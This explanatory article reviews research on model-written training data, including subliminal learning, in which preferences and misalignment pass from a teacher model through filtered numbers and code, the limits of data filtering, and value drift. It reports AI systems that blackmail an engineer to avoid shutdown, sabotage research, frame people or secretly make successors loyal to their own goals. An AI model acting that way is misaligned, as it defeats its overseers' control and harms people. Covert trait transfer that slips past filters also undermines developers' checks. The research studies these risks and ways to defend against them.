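It can, at least in experiments designed to test this. When researchers prompted a model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers, a copy of that model trained on the lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect usually requires teacher and student to share a base model, and its strength varies with the preference, the model and the training settings. Still, developers can't rule out a hidden preference just by checking the content of synthetic data.

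### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning in their 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, which Nature published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They used data with no visible trace of the teacher's preference, whereas the students in the previous section trained on ordinary answers, whose length or style could reveal a teacher's preferences.

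The researchers made the teacher by giving a model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which told it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and filtered out every reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it to name its favourite animal, wording the question 50 different ways.

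Students trained in this way named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The second group serves as a control because training on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals whatever its teacher preferred. The study also compared students whose teachers favoured a different animal. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) note in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that, in the results for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, these students almost never named the target animal, with one or two exceptions.

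Cloud and colleagues also checked whether the filter had missed some hint of owls. They inspected many lists by hand and asked language models to classify them, but neither method reliably revealed the preference. A model given the lists in its prompt could not reliably identify the preference either, even though training on the same lists changed a model.

### Code, reasoning and harmful behaviour

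Preferences also passed through program code. Cloud and colleagues tested a more serious trait with a teacher that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, meaning that it gave harmful answers its developers did not intend. The teacher wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists still became misaligned.

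In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on these solutions gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. This version is closest to ordinary practice, since developers often train models on filtered solutions written by other models.

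A summary by DAIR.AI, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, lists experiments added in the Nature version, including replications on Google's Gemma, transfer of misalignment through code, and transfer between small image classifiers that started from different parameters. The summary also lists transfer of misalignment through reasoning text as new, but the 2025 account already contained it. The Nature abstract is also less strict about which models can pass on a trait. Teacher and student must have the same "or behaviourally matched" base models, whereas the earlier account required the same one.

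### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical parameters, and a small training step then makes the teacher favour owls. If the student takes one sufficiently small training step towards matching the teacher's outputs, that step can't move the student's parameters away from the teacher's, whatever inputs are used.

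The main idea of the proof takes a few lines. Let $d$ be the change in the teacher's parameters. For an input $x$, let the matrix $J(x)$ contain the rates at which the model's outputs change with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\,d$. If the student minimises the squared difference with learning rate $\eta$, its step is

$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, d$$

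The dot product of this step with $d$ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

$$d \cdot \Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\, \lVert J(x)\, d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's change left its output for $x$ unaltered, to a first approximation. Otherwise, the student moves partly in the direction $d$. Training moved the teacher in that direction to strengthen its preference for owls, so a small move along it strengthens the student's preference too. The same reasoning applies to cross-entropy loss if the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities.

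For example, suppose a model has two parameters and outputs $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and training on owls moves the teacher to (0.4, 0.1). The student takes one training step, with a learning rate of 0.1, on inputs that represent different number lists.

| Input | Teacher's output minus student's | Student's step | Dot product with (0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
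| (1, 2) | 0.6 | (0.06, 0.12) | 0.036 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.2 | (0.02, −0.04) | 0.004 |
| (−1, 5) | 0.1 | (−0.01, 0.05) | 0.001 |
| (1, −4) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The inputs have nothing to do with owls, yet the first three all strengthen the student's preference for owls. With the input (−1, 5), the change in the first parameter weakens the preference, but the change in the second strengthens it by more. With (1, −4), the teacher's two changes cancel out, so the student learns nothing.

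The step has to be small. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first input would move the student to (0.3, 0.6), further from the teacher than it began. The shared starting point also matters. Suppose the student begins at (1, 0), as a different base model might. On the first input, its output is 1 and the teacher's is 0.6, so it moves by (−0.04, −0.08). The dot product with (0.4, 0.1) is now −0.024, so the preference for owls gets weaker. This student mostly learns to make up for its different starting point. In real networks, transfer is harder still because two separately trained models use their parameters in different ways.

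### How far the theorem applies to real training

The owl experiment breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The student takes many steps, about 450 in the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues. It learns from sampled numbers, not from the teacher's full probabilities. Most developers also use the optimizer Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately and can therefore change the direction of the overall step. A teacher with a system prompt has the same parameters as the student, so $d$ is zero and the theorem doesn't directly apply. The theorem helps explain the effect, but it doesn't predict that the effect will occur or how strong it will be.

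Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the first of these gaps in a small network. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits using ten outputs, one per digit, and gave it three more outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a student, which had the same starting parameters as the teacher, to match only those three outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, though single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

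The step that copied the teacher's meaningless outputs pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. On average, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.0075. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the component towards better digit recognition from each step where it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three meaningless outputs just as well as before. A developer who doesn't know what trait a teacher has can't do this, because removing the component requires knowing which ability to look for.

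They also tested liminal training, a remedy that earlier researchers had found effective in small language models. It penalises the student for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty that fades during training. In this test it only delayed the transfer, and accuracy still reached 49.0%.

In language models, the choice of optimizer seems to matter more than the theorem suggests. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss to Adam but did not pass on the preference. A few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates and drowned out the signal. Other researchers did get transfer from plain gradient descent by tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not replicate this.

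### How reliable is the effect?

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the main result on Qwen2.5-7B, with five training runs per animal, but the effect varied by animal. Students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control.

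Some of these changes affected how the model answered as well as what it preferred. After training on numbers generated by teacher models that had favourite animals, Qwen gave a valid one-word answer about half the time, down from 99%. It also refused less often to name a favourite politician.

When the same study replaced numbers with chess moves, preferences transferred more weakly. Shortening the numbers from three digits to two or one made transfer stronger, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which also used a Qwen model, reports transfer in all eight of its new tasks. But Ministral-8B, a third model in the reproduction, showed almost no effect with any preference or task. It was trained with the same settings as the other models, so it may be resistant, or it may have needed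 different settings.

Training settings are central to a dispute about whether subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The rank of a LoRA adapter limits how many independent directions of change it can add to each matrix of the network. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at a medium rank that differed by animal, and vanished when training updated all parameters.

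A reply on the forum LessWrong, *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, shows that this conclusion was too strong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a higher one. With tuned learning rates, low ranks passed on the preference from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning also passed it on but needed far more data, up to a million examples for full fine-tuning. For high ranks, 40 passes over the 10,000 examples helped less than two passes over 25,800 distinct examples.

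The reply also found that the usual test can miss a student's shift towards its teacher's favourite. In one full fine-tuning run, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but for about a thousand steps the model almost never named cats. The test used top-p sampling, which never picks tokens whose probability is too low to pass the cutoff.

The system prompt can matter as much as the rank. In one case, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of replies when tested with the default system prompt used in training, which identified the model as Qwen. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. For cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect. A developer who tests the student with a different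 prompt may therefore miss a preference that users could later encounter.

### Different base models

Transfer usually fails between unrelated models. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano influenced students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. These failures suggest that the signal is specific to the model, because any capable student should have been able to pick up a general hint of owls in the numbers.

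There may be exceptions. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Draganov and colleagues showed transfer across models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. But Gisler, He and Qiu point out in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that the filtered answers still contained associations with the trait, so a student from another model family could have learned the trait from them in the ordinary way. That would still be a problem for developers, but a better filter might solve it.

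### Paraphrases and contradictions

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences because number lists are unusual training data. Their teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano. The teacher, prompted to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on topics unrelated to animals. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words linked to the animal.

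Compared with a student of a neutral teacher, students of the biased teachers named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often. The increases for elephants, wolves and owls were between 2.1 and 3.6 points. The paper's significance tests account for differences between questions, but not between training runs, so these smaller effects could be due to chance.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults to their own favourite animals, such as a sentence describing dolphins as vicious bullies. Students trained on the results still showed a stronger preference for the animals, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Repeated mentions of the animals can't explain this, because a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no clear increase. However, the teachers were only rewording sentences, and the neutral teacher's paraphrases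 didn't make the student dislike the animals. Text that argues for a view might counteract the hidden signal more strongly.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) says that paraphrasing destroys the signal and attributes this finding to Schrodi and colleagues (2025). Gisler and colleagues describe the same study as having paraphrased the task prompts, which reduced transfer. The findings don't conflict if it matters who does the rewriting. When the biased teacher writes the paraphrases, its choice of words can carry the signal. When someone else changes the prompts or the finished text afterwards, the teacher's output no longer matches the situation in which it was produced. Hadley and Gultepe also report that shuffling the numbers in each list removed the effect in the original study, so the order of the numbers must carry much of the signal.

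### Competing explanations

Any explanation has to cover both why a prompt about owls changes the numbers a model writes and why training on those numbers changes its answers about owls.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) propose in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that certain tokens are linked. A language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its internal representations, so unrelated tokens have to share directions. If raising the probability of "owl" slightly raises that of "087", a teacher that favours owls will write "087" a little more often, and a student that learns to write "087" will also come to favour "owl". In one test without any training, the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, and its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. They also found that for most animals, the linked numbers appeared more often in lists written by the teacher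 that favoured that animal.

If unlikely tokens carry the signal, removing them should weaken the transfer. When GPT-4.1 nano could write only tokens with a probability above 0.05, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. The preference still transferred, so low-probability linked tokens can't be the whole cause. A more serious problem for this explanation is that transfer survived when Schrodi and colleagues excluded linked tokens from training, according to Blank and colleagues.

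Schrodi and colleagues instead point to a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different favourites would continue a list differently. For example, after "412, 533", a teacher that favours owls might most likely write 654, while one that favours cats might write 671. At most other places, the two would write the same number, so the student learns nothing about the favourite. When the researchers left the divergence tokens out of the loss, the effect disappeared, as Nief and colleagues report. This fits the finding that new examples help more than repeated ones, because each new list may contain more divergence tokens that narrow down which favourite the teacher had.

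Telling tokens show where the signal is, but not why learning them changes answers about animals. Blank and colleagues studied this using steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. They computed one by averaging the difference that a prompt about cats made to the teacher's activations. The student acquired almost no preference when they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, but it did acquire the preference when they replaced the prompt with the direction. Training gave the student a similar direction of its own, and cancelling it removed more than half of the effect.

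This explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more an animal's direction changed the original model's answers, the better the preference for that animal tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. Four animals had directions with no effect on the answers, and none of those four preferences transferred. The explanation also accounts for why preferences fail to transfer between different base models. A direction for cats changes a model's text about cats in ways any model could learn from, but filtering removes that text. It leaves only the direction's side effects on the numbers the model writes, which are specific to that model.

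Hadley and Gultepe agree that the link between the animal and the numbers is an accident of the particular network. They added random noise to the parameters shared by teacher and student, expecting transfer to weaken if it relied on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. They tried only one kind of noise and say the cause may be different in unaltered models.

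Some of their results conflict with the steering-vector explanation. When the researchers steered a teacher with a vector, its students learned that vector, but students of prompted teachers showed little sign of one. Training only a single vector on the prompted teachers' numbers did not pass on the preference. The two teams extracted their vectors differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also used some different models, though both used Llama-3.1-8B. A single direction may summarize a prompt's effect well in some models and poorly in others.

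The signal is weak under any of these explanations, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

### What filtering can and can't remove

Content filters can remove mentions of owls, sinister numbers and wrong solutions, but in these experiments the preference still passed through the remaining data. Statistical filters do little better on single examples. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from neutral ones, and it reached an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. Hadley and Gultepe found traces of the teacher's preferred animal in the gradients that the data produced, but only for steered teachers, and only because they already knew which directions to look for.

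A preference is easier to detect in a whole dataset than in a single list of numbers, because small differences in frequency add up. Zur and colleagues could often tell which animal a dataset came from by counting the numbers linked to each animal. But they had access to the teacher's base model and a list of candidate animals, and a developer looking for an unknown trait would have no such list.

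Filtering can even introduce a preference. The LessWrong reply reproduced a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts from existing pairs of answers, for example from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For a prompt $p$, a chosen answer $y^+$, a rejected answer $y^-$ and a system prompt $s$ about owls, it computes how much $s$ strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid s, p)}{\pi(y^- \mid s, p)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid p)}{\pi(y^- \mid p)}$$

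Training a small model on the 5% of pairs with the highest scores made it mention owls more often. The teacher selected this text but wrote none of it. A developer who has a biased model choose among human-written answers could therefore also pass on the model's bias, although the selection here deliberately targeted owls.

Filters can also fail for reasons other than subliminal learning. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data that pass safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

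The simplest precaution against the model-specific signal is to choose a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. The K2 Team did this, for other reasons, when it used models from two other companies to write mathematics solutions. This precaution doesn't protect against preferences that are visible in the text, such as those in documents that openly describe values. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher for unwanted traits and recording which model wrote which data. The Nature paper recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from.

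None of these experiments shows how often models pass on preferences by accident. The researchers gave the teachers their traits deliberately, usually by prompting them to fill their answers with love for one animal. An ordinary teacher's leanings are probably weaker, and they compete with many others. Most of the traits were also simple. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider favourite animals and trees simplistic and call for research on more complex traits. The misaligned teachers are a partial exception, but the researchers induced their misalignment deliberately too.

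In ordinary self-training, a model learns from answers it wrote without any special prompt. The teacher and student start with the same preferences, so there is no difference to pass on, though filtering and repeated training can still change the model. The risk is greater if a developer generates synthetic data using a system prompt, such as one telling the model to be enthusiastic, and then trains the same base model on the answers without that prompt. The owl experiment used this design. A student trained this way could pick up effects of the prompt that the developer can't see in the text.

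## Does model-written data change the values a model states?

Training on model-written data does change the values a model states, whether or not the developer intends it. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning on general-purpose answers written by models shifted the opinions the trained models expressed, sometimes within the first tenth of training. Other researchers have deliberately used model-written documents to teach particular values. In both cases, the content of the texts explains much of the change. It is less clear whether model authorship matters, since human-written texts also shift stated values.

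### Opinions picked up from general-purpose data

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked what four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families said about contested topics as they learned to follow instructions. The 550 test questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and were based on prompts by people from 75 countries. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. For example, an answer in favour of closing the borders counts as opposing immigration.

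For a model with parameters $\theta$, a topic $T$ and a stance $s$, the score is

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x \in T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[p(s \mid x, y, T)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is one of the model's answers, and $p$ is the probability that GPT-4o gives to the stance. A neutral score of 0.60 on immigration means GPT-4o gave the label "neutral" an average probability of 60%. Free answers avoid some of the problems of fixed-option value questionnaires, but the scores depend on how GPT-4o labels the answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and reported 92% agreement.

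Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca is the GPT-written dataset from the calibration experiments. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral score by 0.38. The score came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its neutral score by only 0.01 and its support score by 0.15.

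The datasets had similar leanings. GPT-4o classed 72.3% of the sampled WildChat entries on these topics as neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca entries as supportive. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency not to take sides. Some of Alpaca's support may come from its tasks, because a requested essay on the benefits of solar power will sound supportive whoever writes it. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions, but the models learned them along with the ability to follow instructions.

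Models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the experiment compares two kinds of synthetic data and has no human-written control. The datasets also differ in size and in their questions. The experiment still shows that synthetic data has no single effect on stated values, which was also true of calibration.

### What preference training added

After supervised fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and compared three methods. PPO uses reinforcement learning with a reward model and a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, its loss is

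$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. If both answers support immigration and differ only in their style, the pair gives the model little reason to change its view. The third method, SimPO, drops the reference model and stops pushing strongly once the better answer leads by a set margin.

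Two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, contain mostly pairs in which both answers take a similar stance. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that training on them causes "minimal to no" change in values, but in their UltraFeedback results, preference training clearly had some effect. On immigration, SimPO raised the support score by 0.18, more than the 0.15 from fine-tuning on Alpaca. On climate change, SimPO raised it by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. The neutral score fell in all nine combinations of method and topic, by 0.05 to 0.24. None of these changes was as large as the 0.38 from fine-tuning on WildChat.

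To see what the methods do when the two answers disagree, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the Llama model's support score on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not change it. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. The same model-written data can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on the training method and the opinions the model already expresses.

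### Political slant over repeated rounds

A slight leaning might grow if a model picks up opinions from synthetic data and then writes the next model's training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-2 in *Bias Amplification*. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally among outlets rated left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. The fine-tuned model then wrote its own version of every article, the next model trained on those versions, and so on for ten generations. A classifier labelled each text's political leaning.

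Before fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles counted as right-leaning. Training on the balanced human articles raised this to 53.7%, and training on model-written articles raised it further, to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth generation. Keeping 10% of the real articles in every round brought the share down to 41.9% by the tenth generation.

These figures are hard to apply to other models. GPT-2 always wrote the most probable next token, which can turn a slight leaning into a near-uniform one. If 55% of a model's plausible continuations lean right, always choosing the most probable one could make far more than 55% of its articles lean right. The quality of the text also deteriorated. In a published example from the first generation, one sentence about Trump's position appears repeatedly, yet the classifier labelled the article centrist with a probability above 99%. The classifier was trained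 on real journalism, so its labels for such text are weak evidence of political opinions.

The conference version of *Bias Amplification* (2025) adds simulations in which bias grows even without sampling errors, the main cause of model collapse. Bias growth and model collapse can therefore have different causes, but the simulations don't show that bias will grow in models used today.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran a broader test on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They first gave a model one of seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about human nature and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. The model then wrote training data for a fresh copy of the original model, which wrote data for another fresh copy, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each generation showed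 the trait, from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score at the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

In most runs, the trait stayed the same or faded. When the models trained on ordinary documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. The growth was also hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but almost disappeared with 26. Ten repeats of the 24-example run, using the same first model and changing only the random seed, showed no growth. With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, a mystical, effusive tone persisted without growing. Traits tend to fade over successive rounds because each model imitates its predecessor imperfectly.

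Repeated DPO, by contrast, could amplify a trait. Each round used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. Training continued from the latest model, which also served as the reference. If the latest model was more superstitious than the original, every round rewarded more superstition, and in some runs the trait became extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model.

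This design assumes that users always prefer the newest model, so it consistently favors the trait, which real feedback may not do. Most of the traits were also much easier to notice than a mild political leaning, and Roe and colleagues did not repeat the news experiment. Even so, their results make the GPT-2 finding look more like a special case than a rule. Amplification also often made the text worse. The most superstitious model produced almost nothing but lucky emojis, which a developer would notice quickly.

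### Documents about how AI systems behave

Developers can also add model-written texts to change a model's values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model behaves the way AI systems behave in its training documents. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents. In two versions, they added model-written documents that made up about 1% of the total. These included news stories, research papers and science fiction in which an AI system faced a difficult choice. The AI system acted as its developers would want in one version's documents but not in the other's.

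To test each model, the researchers told it that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers generated no documents for another 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the undesirable action before any instruction tuning.

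| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions that had no matching documents. Documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect that did not extend to those questions. One possible reason is that the web text already contained many stories about dangerous machines.

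All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 pairs. When a system prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the undesirable action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to steer away from it later.

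The timing of the documents mattered less than one might expect. Adding 500 million tokens of them during a final billion tokens of training gave a score of 15.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% for spreading eleven times as many tokens over all of pretraining. A developer could therefore add such documents to an existing base model, though doing so lowered average performance on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

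These effects are large, but the tests are narrow. Each matching question had, on average, about 2,800 documents in which an AI system chose the desirable action. The other questions test generalisation better, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, and the questions in both offer two options. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. The score measures which action the model picks in a short scenario, and they acknowledge that they did not test how it acts in long tasks with tools.

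### Anthropic's use of model-written values data

Anthropic reported similar methods for its own products in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model working for a company could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The table shows how this rate changed after fine-tuning on different sets of model-written transcripts.

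| Training transcripts | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model turns down a similar temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written with extra instructions about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

For the third and fourth rows, the researchers put the extra instructions in the system prompt while the model wrote the transcripts, then removed them before training. The owl experiment passed on a preference in the same way, though nobody could see that preference in the data. Here, the instructions made the answers explain the model's ethical reasoning more fully, so the visible text could explain the result without a hidden signal.

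The advice data gives the clearest evidence that content matters even when the author stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer, then revised it to fit the values Anthropic had set out for it. Without the revision, misbehaviour after training was 19% instead of about 1%. A model wrote both versions, so the label "model-written" would not have predicted this difference.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents discussing Claude's intended values and on stories about admirable AI characters, none of them specifically about blackmail. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on smaller models, the benefits of such training lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The company designed the training and chose the tests, and it notes that the tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

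### A persona learned from self-written text

A model can also write descriptions of the character it is supposed to acquire. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models (from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families) one of 11 personas at a time, ranging from humorous and loving to malicious. For each persona, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and the researchers used DPO to train each small model to favour those answers over its own ordinary ones.

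Next, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography or a statement of its beliefs, and 2,000 conversations with itself. It was then trained on this text, which was meant to fill in details that the short list of statements had left out. One model with the relaxed persona invented "Low-key Language Assistant" as the meaning of its name, Llama, and listed eight principles it supposedly lived by.

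Maiya and colleagues measured the change through the models' behavior rather than their descriptions of themselves. In a system prompt, they named two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated an Elo rating for each trait, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, a trait rated 200 points above another should be chosen over it about 76% of the time.

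The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after each had learned the loving persona. The ratings also became more spread out, so the models' preferences were stronger as well as more similar. Traits opposed to the persona became less preferred, even though the written statements described only the desired behaviour.

But the ratings may partly reflect the models' habitual tone rather than their choices. A model trained to sound loving may sound that way even when it has chosen "pedantic", and the judge would then record a choice for "supportive". All three models were also trained on answers by GLM 4.5 Air, which later judged them. This could make the models more alike, and it creates the conditions for preference leakage.

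The persona was harder to dislodge after the model trained on text it had written itself. The researchers started conversations with an out-of-character answer from the original model, then asked the trained model to say more. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the second answer. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, was 0.79 for Llama after the first stage of training and 0.95 after both stages. But the second stage also added more training, and no control model was trained on a similar amount of other text. Maiya and colleagues say future work should vary the source of this data, which would show whether it matters that the model wrote the text itself.

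### Human-written data carry values too

Human-written data aren't a neutral baseline for comparison. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from ordinary web text, undesirable choices fell from 45% to 31%. People wrote much of the removed text, including the stories about evil machines. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-2 on politically balanced human journalism made its articles lean further right, before they trained it on any model-written text.

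People's ratings also reflect their values, because raters reward answers they agree with or like. In HH-RLHF, people chose the better of two answers, whereas in UltraFeedback a model scored the answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that models' stances on abortion stayed fairly stable after training on either dataset. But models had written the answers in both datasets, and those in each pair mostly agreed, so the raters had few chances to pass on a different view.

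Human and model authors can give the same story a different slant. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. The instruction-tuned models showed a consistent political bias and differed clearly from the pretrained ones. Training a student model on the generated articles would therefore expose it to a different mix of opinions than training it on the originals. Trhlik and Stenetorp did not train any student models.

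Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, came closer to changing only who wrote the training text, though they measured gender stereotypes instead of stated values. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then gave the model the first 30 tokens of each biography and had it write the rest, so the human and synthetic versions covered the same people and began with the same words. The model wrote about half of the text in the synthetic version.

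Their main test asked the model to pick a person's profession from two options. For each profession $c$, they compared how often it recognised men and women:

$$\text{EO}_c = \Pr(\hat{y} = c \mid y = c, \text{man}) - \Pr(\hat{y} = c \mid y = c, \text{woman})$$

For each profession, the gender gap is the difference between the percentages of men and women the model recognises. If it recognises 90% of male surgeons and 80% of female ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. A combined score over all professions (lower is fairer) rose from 10.3 to 13.2 after training on the human-written biographies, and was 17.5 after one round of model-written ones. The model's score on a general knowledge exam stayed at 42% after that round. So human-written data increased the disparity, and model-written data seem to have increased it further.

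The second increase also followed extra training, so it can't all be attributed to who wrote the biographies. Proskurina and colleagues ran a control in which the model trained repeatedly on the human biographies, but they placed it in an appendix and based their conclusions mainly on the increase since the first model trained on human biographies. The disparity also fluctuated in later rounds, going from 17.4 to 14.2 to 18.3 in one sequence. Another test measured how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to a similar one. After five rounds of training on these completed biographies, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence slightly less often than after training on the human biographies alone.

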